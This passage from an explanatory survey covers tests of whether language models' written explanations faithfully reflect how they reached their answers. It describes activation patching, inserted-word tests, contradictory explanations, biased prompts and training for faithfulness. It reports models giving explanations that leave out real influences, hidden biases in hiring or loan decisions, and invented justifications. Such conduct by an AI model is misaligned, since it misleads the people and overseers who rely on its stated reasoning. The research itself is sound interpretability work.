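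The other test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the words that matter for one output also matter for the other. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored each input word *i* by how strongly a tiny change in its numbers *xᵢ* would affect the model's scores *ℓₖ* for the tokens it wrote:

importance(i) = Σₖ ‖∂ℓₖ / ∂xᵢ‖₁.

Adding up only the answer's tokens gives the words that matter for the answer, and adding up the explanation's tokens gives those that matter for the explanation. The test then has three steps:

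1. Hide the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that matter most for one output, in both the training and test data.
2. Train a new model on the altered data, so that it doesn't fail merely because it has never seen text with gaps.
3. Check whether the *other* output suffers more than it does when the same number of random words are hidden.

On all three datasets, hiding the words that mattered for the explanation hurt the answers more than hiding random words did, though less than hiding the words that mattered for the answers themselves. Hiding the words that mattered for the answers also hurt the explanations more than hiding random words did.

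Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. If an explanation describes how the model chose its answer, it should depend on much the same information as the answer, but a false explanation can do so too. In the uniform example, the word "sleeping" determines the answer and also appears in the explanation. Hiding that word or adding enough noise would damage both. The model would therefore pass both tests, even though its explanation attributes the answer to the uniform.

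### Comparing what happens inside the model

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, criticize using noise for another reason. They gave a small Gemma 2 model pairs of statements and asked which one made no sense. When they added noise, the model assigned both answers about the same probability, as if it could no longer do the task. When they swapped in words that reversed the correct answer, the model switched to the other answer. Changing words is therefore a cleaner test of what the model relies on.

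They built a measure on this, using a technique called activation patching. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each word at each of its layers. The researchers run the model on the original input and save its activations. Then they change a few important words, so that the answer should change, and run it again. Finally, they repeat the second run many times, each time restoring the saved activation for one word *i* at one layer *l*. The effect of that activation is the amount by which it brings back the original output:

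effect(i, l) = p(output | changed input, activation restored) − p(output | changed input).

This produces one map of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. In principle, this could detect the unfaithful explanation about the uniform. If "uniform" were among the changed words, restoring its activations should bring back the explanation but not the answer.

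Yeo and colleagues tested six Gemma 2 models on 100 items per dataset, with explanations written after the answers. The table also gives scores from CC-SHAP, an earlier measure that compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

| Model | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E patching | CoS-E CC-SHAP | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI patching | e-SNLI CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
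| 2B | 42% | 0.13 | 0.62 | 59% | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 2B, chat | 58% | 0.25 | 0.74 | 64% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 9B | 58% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 82% | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 9B, chat | 76% | 0.39 | 0.89 | 90% | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 27B | 68% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 91% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 27B, chat | 76% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 90% | 0.39 | 0.54 |

By the patching measure, answers and explanations share some of their internal causes, but far from all. The measure has no threshold above which an explanation counts as faithful. Even a faithful explanation might score below 1, because a whole sentence has to draw on more of the input than a one-word answer does. The chat models, which had extra training to follow instructions, scored higher than the other models of their size. But unlike the others, they were prompted without worked examples, so the training may not be the only cause.

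Patching and CC-SHAP can rank the same model very differently. On CoS-E, the 27B chat model has the second-highest patching score and the lowest CC-SHAP score. The underlying problem, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, is that nobody can directly observe a model's true reasoning, so there is no gold standard to check either measure against.

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, object that such comparisons show whether the answer and explanation use the same parts of the model, but not what those parts represent. They looked for the explanation's content in the model's activations, though not on NLI or CommonsenseQA. For example, a model asked for the home country of the director of the film *Persona* can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". If its explanation mentions Bergman, they check whether they can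 find Bergman in the activations that led to the answer.

When Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, researchers found the person or thing named in its explanation in the model's internals 69% of the time. For the 2B model, the figure was 48%. When they didn't find it, the model may have gone directly from *Persona* to Sweden, or the detection method may have missed it.

### Has the model already decided?

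Activations can also show whether a model has settled on an answer before it starts to explain, which is what Kumar and Talukdar suspected of the pipeline's explainer. Cox and colleagues recorded activations just before the reasoning began. They averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the averages,

w = μ_yes − μ_no,

to predict its answers to new questions. The closest of their tasks to commonsense question answering was judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. There, a "yes" question got a higher score than a "no" question 81% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. Prediction was weaker on logical deduction, at 69% to 88%, where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy more.

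They then pushed the model toward the wrong answer by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations as it wrote. This changed answers more often than an equally large push in a random direction. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

The Messi case doesn't establish that the model chose its answer first and then invented a justification, though it looks that way. The push continued throughout the writing, so it could have produced the false statement first, and that statement could then have led to the wrong answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether the written reasoning affects the answer. It replaces the activations at the reasoning's words with those from a run without reasoning, then measures how much less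 probable the answer becomes. As a control, it replaces the same number of activations elsewhere.

A model hasn't always decided on an answer when that answer can be read from its activations. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the final answer was no more predictable than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but the score was 0.857 one token before. A reading that late may only detect the word the model is about to write. Cox and colleagues took their reading before any of the reasoning, so this objection applies much less to their result.

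## Does the explanation change when the reasons for the answer change?

If adding a word to the input changes a model's answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. Researchers can check this without looking inside the model. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) gives an NLI example whose premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony. The hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

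An explanation that fails this test has left out something that affected the answer, but one that passes can still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. For example, the model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word "sleeping" appears would change its answer if that word were added to another hypothesis. Its explanation might be that nobody can inspect a uniform while sleeping. This passes because it mentions the added word, even though the model would have answered "contradiction" regardless of what the rest of the hypothesis was.

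### Contradictory explanations

In an earlier test, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for explanations that contradict each other in the output of the e-SNLI pipeline with attention (*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*). For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the pipeline wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." When the hypothesis was "The guy is outside", it wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" and answered "contradiction".

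The search for such pairs had three steps:

1. A program turned each explanation into statements that contradict it. It either deleted a "not" or moved the content into a template for another label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep."
2. A second network, which the researchers had trained to work backward, read the premise and a contradictory statement and wrote a hypothesis that might lead to that statement.
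3. The pipeline explained the new sentence pair. The search succeeded if the explanation exactly matched one of the contradictory statements.

From the 9,824 SNLI test pairs, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers judged 82 of 100 sampled hypotheses realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs, or a success rate of 4.5%. The pipeline probably produces contradictions more often than that, since exact matching misses those that are worded differently. Still, such cases are hard to find by chance, and three manual searches found none.

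Contradictory explanations can still be faithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a dog in a picture when answering one question but misses it when answering another. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" could then both accurately describe how the model reached its answers, and the fault would be in its decisions. The snowboarding example may well be similar, since the pipeline's second model received only the false statement about snowboarding, and that statement therefore did determine the label.

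### Inserted words and rebuilt inputs

Atanasova and colleagues ran the inserted-word test on T5-Base, using all four of Hase and colleagues' designs. They trained another T5 to write short insertions that would change the answer, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. For each method, they tried four positions in the input and four candidates per position. The table gives the combined results of both methods, as a range over the four designs.

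| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those where the explanation left it out | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

These figures count the items for which a search found a failure, so more attempts per item could raise them. The researchers stress that the figures are not estimates of how often explanations are unfaithful. Still, the explanations clearly often leave out influential words. Paraphrases don't account for this, because a manual check of 800 items found none.

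None of the four designs was consistently more faithful than the others. Camburu and colleagues had suggested in the e-SNLI paper that explaining first might make explanations more faithful, but it often did no better on these tests.

The other test in the paper builds a new input from the explanation. If the stated reasons are enough for the answer, the model should give the same answer when given only those reasons. One e-SNLI premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. T5 answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis. T5 answered "entailment", which contradicts its earlier explanation.

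This works for e-SNLI because many explanations follow templates, but a program could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the items. The answer changed for 8% to 10% of all test items, which is 17% to 24% of those the program could rebuild. (The paper's text gives the e-SNLI maximum as 14%, but its results table gives 9.7%.) For ComVE, the program replaced the sensible statement with the explanation, and 23% to 40% of the answers changed. Some of these failures may come from explanations that are true but incomplete, as many human explanations are.

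### Following the explanation's logic

In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) work out what else should be true if the explanation is true, rather than using a random word unrelated to its claim. For example, if a model says that a scene entails "The dog is barking at the girl" and explains that the dog is an animal, it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl."

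Each label has its own rule. For entailment, the explanation says that *A* is *B*, so replacing *A* with *B* in the hypothesis should leave the label unchanged. For contradiction, it says that *A* is not *B*, and the replacement should turn the label into entailment. In the uniform example, an explanation that sleeping is not inspecting would turn "The man is sleeping" into "The man is inspecting", which the premise entails. A neutral explanation says that *A* does not imply *B*, and leads to two new hypotheses, one that should be entailed and one that should stay neutral. The score is

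FTC = 1 − d(p(ŷ), p(y)),

where *d* is the distance between the model's probabilities for the new hypothesis and the label that follows from the explanation.

The paper gives evidence that the score works but doesn't report a failure rate. In the main experiments, the premises were images. One model answered, another wrote the explanations and a third rewrote the hypotheses. When the explainer saw only the label, without the image or the hypothesis, the average score fell from 0.126 to −0.245, while LAS, which measures how much explanations help an observer predict answers, rose slightly. Sia and colleagues also tested whether their score could separate new hypotheses on which the model agreed with people from those on which it didn't. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation, their score got 0.63 to 0.75 and LAS got 0.41 to 0.59. However, these results came after removing items where people's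 own labels didn't follow from the explanation, and the results without this step were negative. The explainer also had no access to how the answering model decided, so its explanations could match that model's behavior only by resembling it.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) applies a similar idea to explanations that cite a missing fact. It supplies that fact and asks the model again. For the man in the suit, this would mean stating in the premise that he is tall. If the model answered "neutral" because "Not all men are tall", its answer should change to "entailment".

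### Predicting answers to related questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had people use a large language model's explanation to infer how it would answer related questions. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

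The researchers had language models write related questions for each explanation. Judges decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and precision is the share of those implied answers that the model gave. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. On a task of picking the reply that people prefer, it was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also replaced the human judges on this second task. Explaining before answering made no clear difference.

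Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 to 0.02), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its behavior more predictable. The precision figures are also flawed, because they don't subtract what a judge could have predicted without the explanation, and because judges filled gaps with their own knowledge. For example, given the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, a judge expects the model to answer "yes" for pigs, but a model that doesn't classify pigs as omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation.

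### Biased prompts

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, kept the question the same and added a bias elsewhere in the prompt. For example, the user might suggest an answer, or the correct choice might be (A) in every worked example. If the bias changes the model's answer but the model's step-by-step reasoning doesn't mention the bias, the reasoning is unfaithful.

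In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran this test on 100 e-SNLI items with Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models. The five base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, passed on 1% to 6% of the items, while their chat versions passed on 18% to 47%. GPT-2 passed on every item because the suggestion had no effect on it.

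None of these models did the task well in this setting. When they reasoned before answering, they got 32% to 42% of the labels right, while guessing would get 33%. A suggestion probably sways such a model more easily than one that can work out the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model can't be expected to mention a bias it doesn't recognize.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) also compares a model's stated reasons with what actually influenced its answer. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, it does this by combining edits to the input with an interpretability method.

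### How far does the answer move?

An explanation that repeats the entire input always passes the inserted-word test because it mentions the inserted word, even though it is uninformative. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out this problem and a second one. A word that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% can change the answer and count as important, while a word that moves it from 1% to 49% counts as unimportant.

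They therefore measure how far all the label probabilities move. If *P(y)* is the probability of label *y* before the insertion and *Q(y)* the probability afterwards, the distance is

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes four horses pulling a carriage, and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny." Llama 2 70B gave "neutral" a probability of 75% and "contradiction" 24%. With "joyous" inserted before "horses" in the premise, it gave "neutral" 5% and "contradiction" 94%, a distance of 0.70 between the two predictions. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The reasoning is bad, but the explanation mentions the word that changed the prediction.

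The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is zero if explanations mention every word or mention words at random. The table compares this score with the simpler measure for Llama 2 models that were given 20 human explanations in the prompt and answered before explaining.

| Model | e-SNLI, word left out | ECQA, word left out | ComVE, word left out | e-SNLI, correlation | ECQA, correlation | ComVE, correlation |
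|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32.5% | 30.4% | 81.3% | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| 13B | 39.4% | 28.6% | 82.0% | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| 70B | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |

ECQA explanations leave out influential words least often, so they score as the most faithful on the simpler measure. But they are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention words with little influence almost as often as influential ones, and their correlations are close to zero. The e-SNLI explanations, especially the largest model's, carry some information about which words influenced the answer. Explaining before answering lowered the correlation on e-SNLI for all three models and raised it on ComVE.

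*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) shows that correlation has its own bias, which favors short explanations. Random insertions rarely change an answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer, so nearly all the evidence comes from words that didn't affect it.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. One model's explanations mention 80% of the inserted words that change its answer and 40% of those that don't. A second model's explanations are shorter and mention 50% of the words that change its answer and 10% of those that don't. If half of the insertions change the answer, the correlation between whether a word is mentioned and whether it changes the answer is 0.41 for the first model and 0.44 for the second, almost the same. If 1.4% of the insertions change the answer, the correlations fall to 0.10 and 0.15.

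To correct for this, the researchers asked each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of harmless words mentioned and took the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if the explanations mention both kinds of words at the same rate and 1 if they separate the two kinds perfectly.

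### Model size and instruction tuning

The 2025 study tested 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations, and every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the tasks. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with size, but the 2025 study is better evidence because theirs had only 11 models and 100 items per task, and they say they can't rule out a trend.

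Instruction tuning has a less consistent effect. Parcalabescu and Frank generally got better scores from chat models than from base models. Siegel and colleagues found that instruction tuning let them control the length of explanations but didn't clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning influential words and leaving out uninfluential ones. Instruction-tuned models had the most faithful explanations on ECQA, but base models that imitated human explanations did best on e-SNLI.

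Length may explain much of this difference, since human explanations are shorter than the instruction-tuned models' on e-SNLI and longer on ECQA. It is still surprising that imitating people, who knew nothing about the model, works about as well as letting the model explain in its own way. Siegel and colleagues suggest that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is good enough to find it, a human-sounding explanation will be accurate by coincidence, even if the model has no insight into its own decision.

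If so, high scores on ordinary commonsense tasks are weak evidence about cases where a model decides in a way people would object to. Siegel and colleagues cite later work on such cases, including hiring, loan approval and university admissions. That work tested eight leading models and found biases that their explanations didn't mention. Some involved gender, race and religion, and others involved things like the formality of an applicant's writing. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) also warns against generalizing, because its results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

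### Training a model to mention what mattered

A model can't learn from human explanations which words influenced its own answer, because that differs from model to model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) instead took the training signal from the model's own behavior. They inserted a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A," into examples from e-SNLI and a dataset of questions about social situations, and trained the model with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

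For inserted words, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. For hints, the correlation reached 0.66 and 0.61, respectively. The improvement carried over to datasets the models hadn't trained on, but hardly at all between inserted words and hints. After training on words, Llama's correlation on hints was 0.18, and Qwen3 showed no such transfer.

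The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for a different task, in which models learned to say "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one of the two pairs may be a mistake. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer, which makes the correlations higher than they would be with ordinary random insertions. Before training, they determined which insertions changed the model's answers, but training may have changed those answers.

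On the yes-or-no task, models got much better at recognizing which insertions had changed their answers, but in their explanations they still tended to say that the inserted word had no effect. Explanations also became shorter after reinforcement learning, especially when they left out the insertion, so they lost some context a reader might want.

Simpler training can also help. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a feature attribution method to find the influential words in an input, then trained models on one-word explanations built from those words. This improved faithfulness on almost all of its classification tasks and explanation styles.

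Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models trained to reason at length before answering can also leave out influences. According to Cheah and colleagues, that paper's test counts only insertions that changed the answer. A model could therefore pass it by mentioning everything, as it could with the original inserted-word test, and long reasoning gives it more room to do so.

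### What else a missing word can mean

An inserted word may change the answer indirectly, by changing how much weight the model gives another word. In one e-SNLI item, a man in a ragged costume plays guitar with a drummer, and the hypothesis describes his "disheveled outfit". T5 answered "entailment". When the random insertion method made the drummer "semi-formal", T5 switched to "neutral", with the explanation "Not all ragged costumes are disheveled." This counts as a failure because the explanation doesn't mention "semi-formal". But "semi-formal" is about clothes, so it may have led T5 to give more weight to the costume. The explanation would then name the immediate cause of the new answer but leave out what triggered it. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they expect it to be rare and think an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway.

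The test can also miss influences on the model's answer. If the input already contains one sufficient reason for an answer, adding a second hardly changes the probabilities, so the test counts the second as unimportant even if the model relies on both. The usual insertions are single adjectives and adverbs, so the test doesn't measure how much a model relies on nouns or verbs. Some insertions produce sentences that make little sense, such as "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall", and a model may not respond to these as it does to ordinary sentences.

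Detecting mentions by matching words misses synonyms and gives credit to explanations that call the inserted word irrelevant. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested this would introduce other errors.

### Consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank object more fundamentally that all these tests compare a model's outputs with one another, not how the model produced them. A model could use one process to answer and another to explain, and still be consistent. It could also use the same internal parts for both and contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call the tests measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

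They also found that Llama 2 7B passed anywhere from 1% to 65% of the e-SNLI items, depending on the test. This is weaker evidence that the tests disagree than it seems, because some evaluate explanations written after the answer and others evaluate reasoning written before it. Most of the models also did little better than guessing on e-SNLI, and when the researchers repeated the older tests on ComVE, the results varied considerably from run to run.

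Their own measure, CC-SHAP, comes closer to the model's workings, but they classify it as a measure of self-consistency too. Among the older tests, the inserted-word test agreed with CC-SHAP most often.

Siegel and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention reveals something about the model's real reasoning. If inserting "blue" changes the answer, the answer depends on "blue" in that context, whatever happens inside the model. Whether an explanation reflects that dependence is part of what faithfulness means. The researchers add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee an accurate account of its reasoning either. One method for identifying what a model "knows" from its activations picked up features that were often unrelated to knowledge.

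The reply is convincing when an explanation fails the test, at least if the inserted word didn't affect the answer through another word. The objection is stronger when an explanation passes, since a model can mention the right word and still misdescribe how it used that word. Siegel and colleagues think that measuring faithfulness reliably may require both tests that change the input and tests that examine the model's internals.
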